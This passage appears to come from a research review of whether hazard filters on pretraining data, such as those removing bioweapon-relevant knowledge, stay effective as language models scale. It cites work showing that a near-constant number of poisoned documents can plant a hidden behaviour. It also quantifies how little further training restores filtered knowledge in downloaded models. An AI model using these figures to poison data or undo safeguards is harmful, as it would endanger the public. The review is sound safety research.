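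The filtered and unfiltered models may not follow the same S-shaped curve relating accuracy to answer loss. For example, lack of practice with the subject's vocabulary could raise a filtered model's loss more than it lowers accuracy. The experimenter can check by plotting accuracy against answer loss for both arms at every size where the unfiltered model scores above chance. If the filtered models consistently lie above the unfiltered curve, the slowdown overstates how much knowledge the filter kept out. The published ladders lack the data for this check, because Rathi and Radford had useful exam scores at only one size and Roland and colleagues measured only loss.

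## Whether the loss of target knowledge persists in larger models

A filter can remain effective in larger models in two senses. The filtered model may continue to know less about the target subject than a matched unfiltered model, or its knowledge may stay below a fixed level, such as the level at which it could help someone make a weapon. A developer worried about misuse needs the model's knowledge to stay below that fixed level. The published experiments mostly measure the gap between the matched models, which has so far persisted in larger models.

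### The case that filtering holds

In both series of models that include a filtered model at every size, the compute slowdown on the removed subject grew with model size. Glarou and Jaggi's results at four sizes fit this pattern. Their document filter raised the average loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.39 at 113 million parameters, 1.24 at 224 million, 1.37 at 521 million and 1.27 at 1.03 billion. The gap shows no clear trend, but even a constant gap means a growing slowdown, because each further drop in loss takes a larger multiple of compute.

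O'Brien and colleagues trained their models with about 7.5 times the compute of the largest model in any of the ladders, Roland and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter model. Filtering still lowered scores on the target subject, and the filtered models had not caught up with the unfiltered ones after 300 million tokens of further training. Some of the loss should also be permanent, because no model can learn an arbitrary fact that its training text neither contains nor implies.

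All of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Frontier models train on far more text and learn more from each document, and either difference could make a filter less effective.

### Missed documents in a larger corpus

In a test on labeled documents, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a recall of 98%, meaning it missed 2% of the target documents. If recall stays the same as the corpus grows, the number of missed documents grows too.

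The table applies 98% recall to two corpora, one like theirs, with 410 million web documents and 500 billion tokens, and one with 15 trillion tokens. It assumes that 1% of documents contain target knowledge, roughly the share in their web text. It also gives figures for one invented fact that appears in one of every 10,000 target documents.

| | 500 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
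| Target documents | 4.1 million | 123 million |
| Target documents the filter misses | 82,000 | 2.5 million |
| Missed share of the whole corpus | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Documents with the invented fact, unfiltered | 410 | 12,300 |
| Documents with the invented fact, filtered | 8 | 246 |

The large filtered corpus contains the fact 246 times, 60% as often as the small unfiltered one. If a filter misses a share m of the target documents and the corpus grows k-fold, the number of exposures is multiplied by k × m. With m at 2%, a filtered corpus of 25 trillion tokens contains as much target text as an unfiltered corpus of 500 billion, and a filtered corpus of 80 trillion contains 3.2 times as much as that unfiltered corpus.

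The blocklist's recall on web text may be lower than 98%. O'Brien and colleagues measured 98.02% on research papers and rewritten versions of them. Adding web documents to the test raised the figure to 98.21%, but those documents came from text the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. Its recall on ordinary web pages is therefore unknown. If it were 90%, a filtered corpus of only 5 trillion tokens would contain as much target text as the small unfiltered one.

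Other considerations make the example too pessimistic. A developer who collects 30 times as much text may not find 30 times as much specialist biology. The blocklist also lets through documents with fewer than two of its technical terms, and these probably contain less detail than the ones it catches.

But a model can sometimes learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 learned basic French from short French passages inside English documents. A filter that judges whole documents could easily keep an article with two hazardous sentences.

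### Whether the count or the share matters

The missed documents in the table increase 30-fold in number but stay at 0.02% of the corpus. A larger corpus alone makes an imperfect filter less effective if learning depends on the number of exposures to missed documents, but not if it depends on their share of the corpus. This distinction matters most for small models trained on trillions of tokens.

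Some experiments suggest that the count matters more. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the training data of 360-million-parameter models and varied how often each one appeared. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these facts rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and leveled off near 1,000. If that curve applied to the fact in the table, going from 8 to 246 exposures would cover most of the steep rise.

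Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a nearly constant number of documents planted in the training data was enough for an attacker to create a hidden behavior. This held in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the training data grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Shilov and colleagues conclude that larger models need increasingly accurate classifiers for the same protection. In the table's example, keeping the number of missed documents at 82,000 would require a recall of 99.93% at 15 trillion tokens.

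That conclusion may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the planted behaviors as simple and low-stakes. Planted documents can all contain the same lesson, while the documents a filter misses on a technical subject are spread over thousands of facts. The number of exposures to each fact is therefore more informative than the total number of missed documents.

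The strongest evidence that the share of training text matters comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They wrote biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them with educational web text. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies learned almost none of them when they made up a quarter of the training text or less. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%.

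More training hardly helped below that threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the researchers trained the small model on 512 billion tokens, so it saw each biography about 3,000 times. That was about three times as often as it should have needed, judging by the invented-facts experiment, but its accuracy stayed near zero.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model has limited capacity, and training fills it with whatever lowers average loss most. Learning a rare fact lowers the average very little, so a small model's capacity goes to common patterns in web text instead. A larger model can learn the useful common patterns and still have capacity left for rarer facts.

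There is also evidence that a lower share of the training data doesn't always hurt learning. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compares models of the same size trained on 10 million and 100 million words. Some rare words appeared the same number of times in both corpora, so their share of the larger one was a tenth as high. The models trained on the larger corpus still learned these words better, apparently because the extra text taught them more about context. Both corpora are tiny, and learning a word is different from learning a fact, but permitted biology text might similarly help a model learn more from each document the filter missed.

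These results are compatible if the share matters mainly when a model is short of capacity. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism that would have this effect. They trained small networks on 32 tasks, some much rarer than others. In one test they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little each time the task came back, then lost it as training on the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks kept more of what they had learned and built on it.

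The researchers then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and inserted new tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In the experiments with small networks, training ten times longer did not lower the loss further. Training a small model for longer is therefore not enough to find out what a large model would learn from documents the filter missed.

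A direct test would hold constant the number of documents the filter misses, enlarge the corpus, and repeat the comparison at another model size. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorization, suits this test because it includes models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, with separate models at each size trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens.

### How many exposures a larger model needs

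Larger models learn more from the same text. The five models in *Neurograf v1* (2026), a Romanian model family, were all trained on the same 131 billion tokens, and a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a score about 19.6 percentage points higher on a factual quiz. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

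Gu and colleagues measured how fast the threshold falls. They gave 10,000 biographies very different frequencies, trained models of several sizes and found the lowest frequency at which each model still answered 80% of questions correctly. The results fit

threshold frequency ∝ (number of parameters)^(−1.15)

They found a similar downward trend in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training data.

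This relates a filter's recall to model size. A filter with 98% recall makes each fact 50 times rarer if its misses are spread evenly. A model needs about 30 times as many parameters to lower the threshold 50-fold, since 30^1.15 is about 50. By this rule, a filtered model with 200 billion parameters would learn the same facts as an unfiltered model with 6.86 billion. At a trillion parameters, the threshold would be about 308 times lower, and a filter would need 99.7% recall to limit the model to those facts.

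At a trillion parameters, the unfiltered twin would still learn facts 50 times rarer than the rarest ones the filtered model could learn. The filter would protect the public only if the hazardous facts were too rare for the filtered model to learn.

A different kind of evidence gives a less favorable exchange rate. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They then checked automatically whether the references were real. They fitted

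quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation in quality.

In simpler straight-line fits, quality rose by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in parameters within the Llama family, and by 0.08 for each tenfold increase in works on the topic. A 50-fold cut in the text would then lower quality by 0.14, and a model only four times as large would make up for it. This estimate probably understates the effect of a filter because, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, a topic with more papers has more facts to learn as well as more repetition of each. The models also differ in more than size, and nobody removed anything from their training data.

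I wouldn't rely on either number for a real filter, because biographies and references are both lists of arbitrary details, and the biography rule requires a long extrapolation. But both imply that growth in model size can offset incomplete filtering, and the growth from 7 billion parameters to a trillion exceeds both estimates.

Threshold effects also make small-model tests less reliable. The documents that a filter misses may be too rare for a small model to learn anything from, so the filter looks complete. A larger model could cross the threshold and learn much from the same documents. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's performance on a small subject may be weak evidence of a larger model's. They expect changes to be less sudden in real data, because different facts have different thresholds.

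What a model learns also depends on which documents the filter misses. A filter with 98% recall might miss 2% of the documents on every topic, which makes each fact 50 times rarer and may put many below the threshold. Another filter with the same recall might miss every document on one topic that makes up 2% of the subject. Facts on that topic would keep their full frequency, and the model would learn them as if there were no filter. Developers should therefore measure recall separately for each topic and each kind of document.

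### Classifier errors and stricter thresholds

Rathi and Radford studied errors directly by flipping some of their token classifier's labels at random, from medical to non-medical and the reverse. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. If r is the share of labels flipped, the new error rate is

error rate = 0.11 + 0.78 × r

so flipping 5% of the labels raises it to about 15%. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. The slowdown on medical text followed a power law in the error rate, so it dropped sharply with the first extra errors and more slowly after that.

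A little label noise can do this much damage because a good filter leaves so little target text. If a classifier misses 2% of the target text, flipping 1% of its labels at random raises the missed share to almost 3%, which leaves nearly 50% more target text in the training data.

Rathi and Radford found a partial remedy in setting a stricter threshold, which also removes more harmless text. They masked different shares of the training tokens and trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each setting. With enough compute, the stricter settings came closer to the goal of high loss on medical text and low loss on everything else, though stricter filtering made the models worse overall. Rathi and Radford reason that a strict filter removes nearly all of the target text but leaves some harmless text, from which a large model can still learn harmless subjects.

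This argument depends on large models learning well from small amounts of text, but that ability also makes missed hazardous documents dangerous. A stricter threshold helps only if it removes target text much more thoroughly than harmless text. If it left half of the harmless text and a thousandth of the target text, the difference would probably be large enough. A stricter threshold would do little about a topic that the classifier doesn't recognize at all, because documents on that topic would get low scores and still pass.

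The experiment also used the researchers' best classifier at every threshold. They didn't combine the deliberately noisy labels with stricter thresholds, so their conclusion that a bad classifier can still make a good filter is partly an inference. In another test, they trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents. Filtering with these classifiers worked only slightly worse, but the gap grew with model size.

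Better classifiers may be hard to build for frontier models. Rathi and Radford took many of their labels from Claude Sonnet 4, which is far more capable than the models they trained. A developer filtering data for its most capable model has no stronger model to provide the labels.

One experiment simulated this problem by training strong classifiers on labels from weak ones. The strong token classifier outperformed the weak one that labeled its training data, but the strong document classifier did worse than its weak counterpart. This result is discouraging for the published hazard filters, which remove whole documents.

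Another option is a training method that still works when some target documents are missed. Shilov and colleagues confine the target subject to one part of the network, which they later remove. They measured how much the rest of the network learned from unlabeled Spanish text, and this share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. When up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, the rest of the largest model learned as much as an ordinary model would from 0.5% to 2% of that text. The trend is encouraging, but all of these models are very small.

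### Working out removed knowledge from neighboring subjects

Even a perfect filter leaves the rest of biology and chemistry in the corpus. A capable model might combine the remaining facts to reach a conclusion that appears only in the removed documents. Such inference can't recover arbitrary details, but it could recover a procedure that follows from general laboratory methods.

Shilov and colleagues came closest to testing this. When they removed neighboring subjects along with biology, their model had less knowledge of biology than when they removed biology alone. But the neighboring articles included some mislabeled biology, so the experiment can't show whether the model had been inferring biology from related subjects or learning it from the mislabeled text. They also tested only one model size.

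O'Brien and colleagues' most heavily filtered 6.86-billion-parameter model scored at chance on the cloze version of WMDP-Bio, so it showed no sign there of having reconstructed the filtered knowledge. It scored 10 points above chance on the multiple-choice version, but part of that margin could come from using ordinary biology to rule out wrong answers, which is a weak form of inference.

The two ladders with filtered models at every size don't show whether larger models reconstruct the removed knowledge, because they measure loss on target text. A filtered model can lower that loss by inferring the removed facts, by learning from documents the filter missed, or by getting better at English. Its steady improvement with size could therefore reflect a lot of reconstruction or none.

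A cleaner test would use documents that the experimenter writes about an imaginary subject. Some of the facts in them would be arbitrary, and others would follow from documents the filter keeps. No target text could get past the filter unnoticed, because the experimenter would have written all of it. If filtered models got better at questions about the inferable facts as they got larger, but stayed at chance on the arbitrary ones, they would be inferring what the filter removed. The result might depend on whether the models can reason before answering, so the experimenter should test them both with and without reasoning.

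Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would remain useful even if very capable models could recover the missing knowledge. Such a model would have to reason about the hazardous subject at length, and a monitoring program could detect that reasoning more easily than a short answer from memory. Monitoring works this way only if the developer runs the model on its own servers and the model writes out its reasoning.

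### Recovery cost by model size

The amount of further training needed to recover the lost knowledge is less reassuring than the slowdown. Glarou and Jaggi measured it at four model sizes, using loss on PubMed papers. They also measured it for DETER, their method of suppression during pretraining, which adds training steps that make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The percentages below assume 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, about what they used.

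| Parameters | Document filter, tokens to recover | Share of pretraining tokens | Token filter, tokens to recover | Document filter + suppression, tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.0058% | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.0027% | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.0012% | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
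| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

The document-filtered model with 1.03 billion parameters recovered after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. As a share of pretraining tokens, the data needed for recovery fell about 12-fold from the smallest model to the largest, mostly because the largest model had nine times as many pretraining tokens. The number of recovery tokens fell by only about a quarter, which could be chance, since each model had only one pretraining run. The safer conclusion is that the larger document-filtered model needed no more data to retrain than the smaller one.

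Each token takes more operations in a larger model, so the compute needed for recovery rose about sevenfold, while pretraining compute rose about 80-fold. Even so, recovery at the largest size took roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, which would cost less than a cent at Grok 4's estimated price per operation.

The slowdown can rise while recovery stays this easy because the slowdown is measured by comparing training runs from scratch, but recovery starts with a finished model. A model trained from scratch learns the target subject from general text along with everything else. The finished model already knows the language and neighboring subjects, and it trains only on target text.

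The shape of the loss curve also contributes. The slowdown can grow even while the gap in loss shrinks, as in the invented size ladder. Further training has to close only the gap, and a larger model usually learns more from each token. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the gap on medical questions barely shrank as models grew, so faster learning probably matters more there.

Which measure matters depends on what an attacker can do. The slowdown is more relevant if the attacker can only send prompts to a model on a company's servers, because they have to work with what the model learned in pretraining. An attacker who can download the model can also train it further, so what matters then is how much training it takes to recover the knowledge. A filter may cause a greater slowdown in larger models without making the knowledge any harder to recover.

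The figure of 100,000 tokens does not apply to filters in general. Shilov and colleagues' 254-million-parameter model needed 85 million tokens of biology text to recover, about 700 times as many as Glarou and Jaggi's model of similar size. The studies used different subjects, text and training settings, and Glarou and Jaggi searched for the settings that gave the fastest recovery. Matching the loss on medical papers is also easier than learning the facts in them. Exam questions would better measure what an attacker gains, but we have no exam-based measurements of how many tokens recovery takes at different model sizes.

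At every model size, recovering the target knowledge took more tokens after suppression during pretraining than after document filtering alone. It took 3 times as many at 113 million parameters and 20 times as many at 1.03 billion. The increase at the largest size came even though Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker suppression setting there to limit damage to general performance.

Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of that model's pretraining data. Part of the advantage may also be temporary. When the researchers continued the attack well past the recovery point, the suppressed models ended up level with the token-filtered ones on medical questions, and this happened sooner at 1.03 billion parameters than at 521 million. Suppression also depends on the same classifier as the filter. Documents that the classifier misses stay in the ordinary training data and are never used in the suppression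 steps, so suppression can counteract them only if its effects spread beyond the text used in those steps.

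## Whether the cost to other abilities persists in larger models

Filtering also leaves a model with less harmless knowledge, and that loss may change as models grow. A developer mainly needs the model's hazardous knowledge to stay below a fixed level, but for harmless knowledge the gap between the filtered model and a matched unfiltered model matters more, because customers can compare the filtered model with a competitor's unfiltered one.

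### Why the cost could grow or shrink

A filter can't remove knowledge that a small model wouldn't have learned anyway, so a small-model test can miss damage to other abilities as easily as it can miss a drop in target knowledge. Suppose a billion-parameter model can only guess at questions about vaccine design, but a frontier model would learn the subject. The same filter could leave the small model's score unchanged and greatly lower the frontier model's. Experimenters can easily overlook this because they are hoping to see no drop in other abilities.

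On the other hand, larger models need fewer examples to learn a fact. Gu and colleagues' rule for invented biographies gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. If a filter removes half of the documents that contain a harmless fact, a model 1.8 times as large makes up for the loss. For a hazardous fact and a filter with 98% recall, the model would have to be about 30 times as large. Larger models could therefore regain much of the harmless neighboring knowledge long before they regain the hazardous core. But a filtered model may still trail its unfiltered twin, because some facts appear only in the removed documents and the twin also learns more as it grows.

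Experiments on hazard filters are too small to show which effect is stronger. There is more evidence across model sizes on quality filters, which remove poor text, such as repetitive or garbled pages, rather than dangerous text.

### Raw web text at high compute

Mohri and colleagues found that raw web text beats quality filters at high compute, but the result depends on both model size and length of training. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample, the five filters kept 2.1% to 50.4% of the tokens. The raw text gave a lower loss than any of the filtered sets once models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough.

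On larger samples, models needed much more training before raw text beat RefinedWeb, a filter that kept 13% of the tokens. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, about three over 2 billion tokens and about ten over 10 billion. A sample 15 times as large therefore took about 150 times as much training. With 80 million parameters, raw text beat RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but never on the largest.

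Mohri and colleagues explain this by capacity, much as Gu and colleagues explain why small models miss rare facts. In a small model, the patterns in poor text crowd out useful ones. The researchers proved a version of this for a simple linear model that can hold r patterns. Its lowest possible error is

lowest error = noise + the sum of σⱼ² over the patterns it has no room for

where σⱼ² is the amount by which learning pattern j lowers the error. The model keeps the r patterns with the largest values.

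By the same reasoning, a hazard filter could look harmless in a small test. Suppose learning general English lowers the error by 5, learning the patterns of junk pages by 3, and learning harmless virology by 1.

| Patterns the model can hold | No filter | Junk removed | Virology removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | English | English |
| 2 | English, junk | English, virology | English, junk |
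| 3 | English, junk, virology | English, virology | English, junk |

Removing the junk helps only the middle model, which then has room for virology. Removing the virology instead doesn't hurt the two smaller models, which had no room for it, but the largest model loses it. Real models are far more complicated, but this example shows why finding no loss at one size is weak evidence that there will be none at the next.

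The researchers also tested the idea by adding junk text. They took extra web pages, shuffled the words within each page, and added them to the original sample in amounts up to eight times its size. The 15-million-parameter model did worse with any amount of shuffled text. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except at the largest amount, where the researchers stopped training before it could catch up. A shuffled page about France still mentions Paris, so a large model can learn something from it.

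The improvement appeared after about 11 billion training tokens, by which point a model without the extra pages had trained on its sample 16 times. Even scrambled text may be worth adding when a model has so little new text to learn from. The result may not apply to a developer who can replace filtered documents with fresh ones.

### The forecast of 10³⁰ FLOPs

Mohri and colleagues also estimated how much compute it would take for raw text to beat RefinedWeb on the full pool of 240 trillion tokens. They fitted one trend to runs with 600 training tokens per parameter and another to runs that make four passes over the pool. Both fits had an R² above 0.99, and under both, raw text would overtake RefinedWeb near 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times the training compute of Grok 4. The researchers cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOPs for the largest training runs in 2030.

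The agreement between the two trends offers only limited reassurance, because both come from the same measured crossings. Each trend has at most five points, one for each model size, and the researchers extrapolated some crossings from runs that stopped before reaching them. The two trends also describe very different models. At 10³⁰ FLOPs, training on 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with 17 trillion parameters and about 42 passes over the pool, while training for four passes implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

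The full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample. On that sample, the billion-parameter model reached its crossing at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the forecast of 10³⁰ FLOPs extrapolates across more than a billionfold increase in compute. An error of 0.1 in the exponent relating compute to pool size would change the forecast by a factor of 2.7, and an error of 0.5 would change it by a factor of about 150. The experiments give good reason to expect filters to become less useful as compute grows, but 10³⁰ FLOPs is only a rough guess at the compute needed for raw text to outperform filtered text.

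### Lighter filters for larger runs

In those experiments, the filtered samples were smaller, so models repeated them more often. Some of the filters' disadvantage at high compute therefore comes from repetition. The scaling experiments in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) don't have this problem, because no model trained on the same text twice. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to questions from ten standard benchmarks, then trained models on the top 3%, 10% or 30% of the tokens, or on all of them.

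The 3% filter gave the best benchmark scores below about 10²¹ FLOPs, and the 10% filter was best around 10²². Beyond 10²³, the researchers expect the 30% filter to win, although the largest run in their fits used only 6 × 10²¹. They summarize the trend as

best share to keep, in percent = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is training compute in FLOPs. With ten times the compute, a developer should keep about 1.8 times as much text.

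The formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, less than a tenth of Grok 4's compute, whereas Mohri and colleagues forecast 10³⁰ FLOPs. The forecasts differ at least partly because Mohri and colleagues started from raw Common Crawl, while the 100% here refers to a collection that other researchers had already cleaned. The researchers also acknowledge that the formula may fail near 100%.

When model size stayed fixed and only training got longer, the best filter became lighter much more slowly. This fits the capacity explanation, since longer training doesn't add capacity. Filtering still helped the largest models in the study, which had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 10% filter gave an average score of 67.5, compared with 64.9 for the same collection unfiltered.

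The choice of tests can hide a filter's harm to other abilities at any model size. Starting from another web collection, the researchers compared 7-billion-parameter models trained with their filter and with DCLM's standard quality filter. The model trained with their filter scored higher on the ten benchmarks used to design it, 66.5 against 64.8, but lower on a separate set, 44.2 against 46.3. A developer who tested a hazard filter only on the benchmarks used to tune it could miss a similar loss.

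### What small runs can predict

An effect can change sign even between two small model sizes. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) compared FineWeb-Edu, which keeps educational pages, with RefinedWeb, which filters more generally. It used models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters, trained at about 50 tokens per parameter.

| FineWeb-Edu compared with RefinedWeb | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
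|---|---|---|
| Language inference | +5.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Science questions | +2.1 points | +2.5 points |

Language inference means deciding whether one statement follows from another. The educational filter improved this ability in the smaller model but worsened it in the larger one, so the smaller test alone would have been misleading. The filter's effect on science questions barely changed between the two models.

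The language-inference reversal may be partly noise. One of the four tests in that group, CB, has fewer than 60 questions in its standard validation set, so a single answer changes its score by almost 2 points. On another, MNLI, the 240-million-parameter models that scored higher before fine-tuning tended to score lower afterward. The reversal was smaller after fine-tuning but still present. Fan and colleagues recommend testing data choices at several sizes before a large training run, which is sensible even if this reversal is due to chance.

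Small training runs often identify the better of two datasets. Across the 300 possible pairs of datasets in Magnusson and colleagues' *DataDecide* experiments, the ranking of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset at a billion parameters about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *DataDecide* also tested eight methods that fit trends across several model sizes, and none predicted better for the same compute.

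*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* recommends training small models at very low learning rates to better predict results in larger ones. Choosing better benchmarks can also help, since Heineman and colleagues found small runs more reliable on benchmarks where the differences between models' scores are large relative to the noise.

The 80% figure probably overstates how well small runs would rank hazard filters. Many of the 25 datasets came from different sources, while a filtered corpus and its unfiltered original may share more than 90% of their documents, and small differences are harder to rank. Also, if tokens grow in proportion to parameters, going from 150 million to a billion parameters increases compute only 44-fold, while Grok 4 took 22,000 times as much compute as O'Brien and colleagues' models.

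The true ranking of filter strengths can also change with scale, and running more seeds doesn't solve that problem. Keeping 3% of the text is best at 10²⁰ FLOPs but not at 10²³, so even a perfectly precise comparison at the smaller scale would lead to the wrong choice at the larger one.

Predicting the ranking is also easier than predicting the size of a difference. Suppose filter A lowers a billion-parameter model's biology score by 0.5 points and filter B lowers it by 1.5, while in a frontier model the losses are 3 and 9 points. The small test correctly favored A but underestimated both losses by a factor of six. That is good enough for choosing between A and B, but not for deciding whether to filter at all. We can usually guess that a biology filter will lower biology scores somewhat, so confirming that the filtered model is worse than the unfiltered one adds little. The developer needs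 to know how much worse, which the 80% figure doesn't measure.

### Removing 1% of the text or 90%

Most quality filters remove far more text than hazard filters do. RefinedWeb removed 87% of the tokens in Mohri and colleagues' sample, while O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed between about 1% and 8% of the web documents. In the usual formula for loss, the term that depends on the amount of data, D, is B / D^q, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated q at about 0.28. Removing 1% of the text without replacing it raises that term by 0.3%, and removing 90% raises it by 91%. These percentages are the same at every scale, but the term itself shrinks as D grows. Having less text because of a hazard filter therefore raises loss only slightly, and should raise it even less when D is larger.

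A filter that removes 1% of a corpus can still remove 90% of one subject. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, for example, could easily flag most textbook chapters on viruses. In such a subject, a hazard filter removes about as large a share of the text as a quality filter removes from the whole web. Some text that quality filters remove is useless to a small model but valuable to a large one, and the same may be true of the text a hazard filter removes from that subject. I would therefore check whether the loss in harmless virology grows with model size before checking the average score.

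The comparison is limited because quality filters and hazard filters remove different text. A quality filter tries to remove the least useful pages, which is why it helps small models, whereas a hazard filter removes some of the most informative pages on its subject. We should therefore expect hazard filtering to give small models little benefit in neighboring subjects, and to worsen performance there once models are large enough for the unfiltered one to have learned something. In distant subjects it may help slightly, as in Shilov and colleagues' experiment.

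Mohri and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for some optimism. They treat a large, fully trained model's answer as a vote among similar training examples. To estimate how such votes might go, they had GPT-5 mini judge web documents that matched keywords from MMLU questions. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it, so the correct answer would get about 92% of the vote.

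If a hazard filter removed nine tenths of both groups, the correct answer would still get 92%. The model would lose the answer only if the filter left no relevant documents. On this view, a large model loses little when a filter thins out a harmless subject, and loses a lot only when the filter removes it completely. A real model may need several documents to learn a fact, so the theory probably understates the damage from thinning. It still suggests that counting the documents left on each harmless topic after filtering would be a useful check.

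### Biology beside medicine

The most direct evidence on hazard filters comes from experiments that removed medical text and tested models on biology. Glarou and Jaggi measured the effect at four model sizes. Their document filter removed 20% of the tokens. On labeled documents, it caught 99% of the medical ones, but more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical. The table shows how much filtering raised the average loss on correct answers.

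| Parameters | Biology, document filter | Other MMLU subjects, document filter | Biology, token filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +0.49 | +0.03 | +0.80 |
| 224 million | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | +0.40 | +0.01 | +0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | +0.44 | +0.03 | +1.01 |

With the document filter, the rise in loss on biology was between 24% and 35% of the rise on medical questions, with no clear trend across model sizes. All the figures dip at 224 million parameters, which suggests that the unfiltered model at that size was slightly worse than usual. Each size had only one unfiltered pretraining run, so an unusually weak baseline would shift every figure for that size.

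The token filter's increase at the largest size is hard to interpret because Glarou and Jaggi raised the share of tokens it removed there from 15% to 20%. At every size, the token filter harmed biology about as much as the document filter did, relative to each filter's effect on medicine. Its trade-off was therefore almost no better on this measure, whereas Rathi and Radford found that token filtering had an advantage when they measured loss on research papers.

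Even when the gap in loss stays steady, the compute slowdown grows with scale. If we treat the growing slowdown on medicine as a sign that the filter becomes more effective in larger models, we also have to treat the growing slowdown on biology as a sign that its collateral damage increases.

Other experiments found smaller costs. In Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models, token filtering slightly lowered scores on multiple-choice biology questions and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. In Roland and colleagues' series of models, the cost to general text and virology stayed about the same up to 5 billion parameters. But that series removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp while keeping virology, which is a much easier test than removing hazardous biology while keeping closely related harmless biology.

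Filtering can also affect how well a developer can control the model. Rathi and Radford tested whether a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell medical tokens from other tokens. The classifier did worse on small models trained with token filtering than on unfiltered ones, but the gap closed as the models grew. A larger filtered model may therefore be able to identify the filtered subject despite having learned little about it, which would help a developer train it to refuse questions on that subject.

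Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. This is worrying for hazard filters that remove whole documents, and tests of knowledge alone wouldn't have revealed it. They ran the refusal test only at 1.8 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the problem would get better or worse in a larger model.

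## Getting evidence at frontier scale without training two frontier models

Frontier developers could test a filter on models far larger than any academic group can train. They have published little about the filters they already use. Several designs would let them learn a lot about a filter without training a complete second model.

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for its gpt-oss models with hazard filters reused from GPT-4o. The pretraining section of the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) doesn't explain how the filters worked or how much text they removed, and it includes no comparison with an unfiltered model.

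OpenAI could have afforded that comparison. Training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours, and the smaller one took slightly more than a tenth as many. At $4 per H100-hour, training an unfiltered version would have cost about $8 million for the larger model and about $1 million for the smaller one.

OpenAI did make an unmatched comparison, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The company had also cut the text from several biology datasets by about half when training gpt-oss-120b. The researchers compared this model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general scores whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After both models were trained not to refuse, gpt-oss-120b did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The researchers concluded that halving the data had no substantial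 effect.

This is weak evidence about hazard filters. The two models differed in more than their biology data, and it is unclear from the comparison whether o4-mini's data went through the same hazard filter. If it did, the result concerns only the cut in general biology. That cut was also mild enough that a model less than twice as large could make up for it under Gu and colleagues' rule.

Anthropic's system cards are less specific about data filtering than OpenAI's. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. *Claude Fable 5*, the 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, has almost the same wording. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons. In response, it lists protections such as classifiers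 that screen conversations, access controls and security against model theft, but it doesn't list a pretraining filter.

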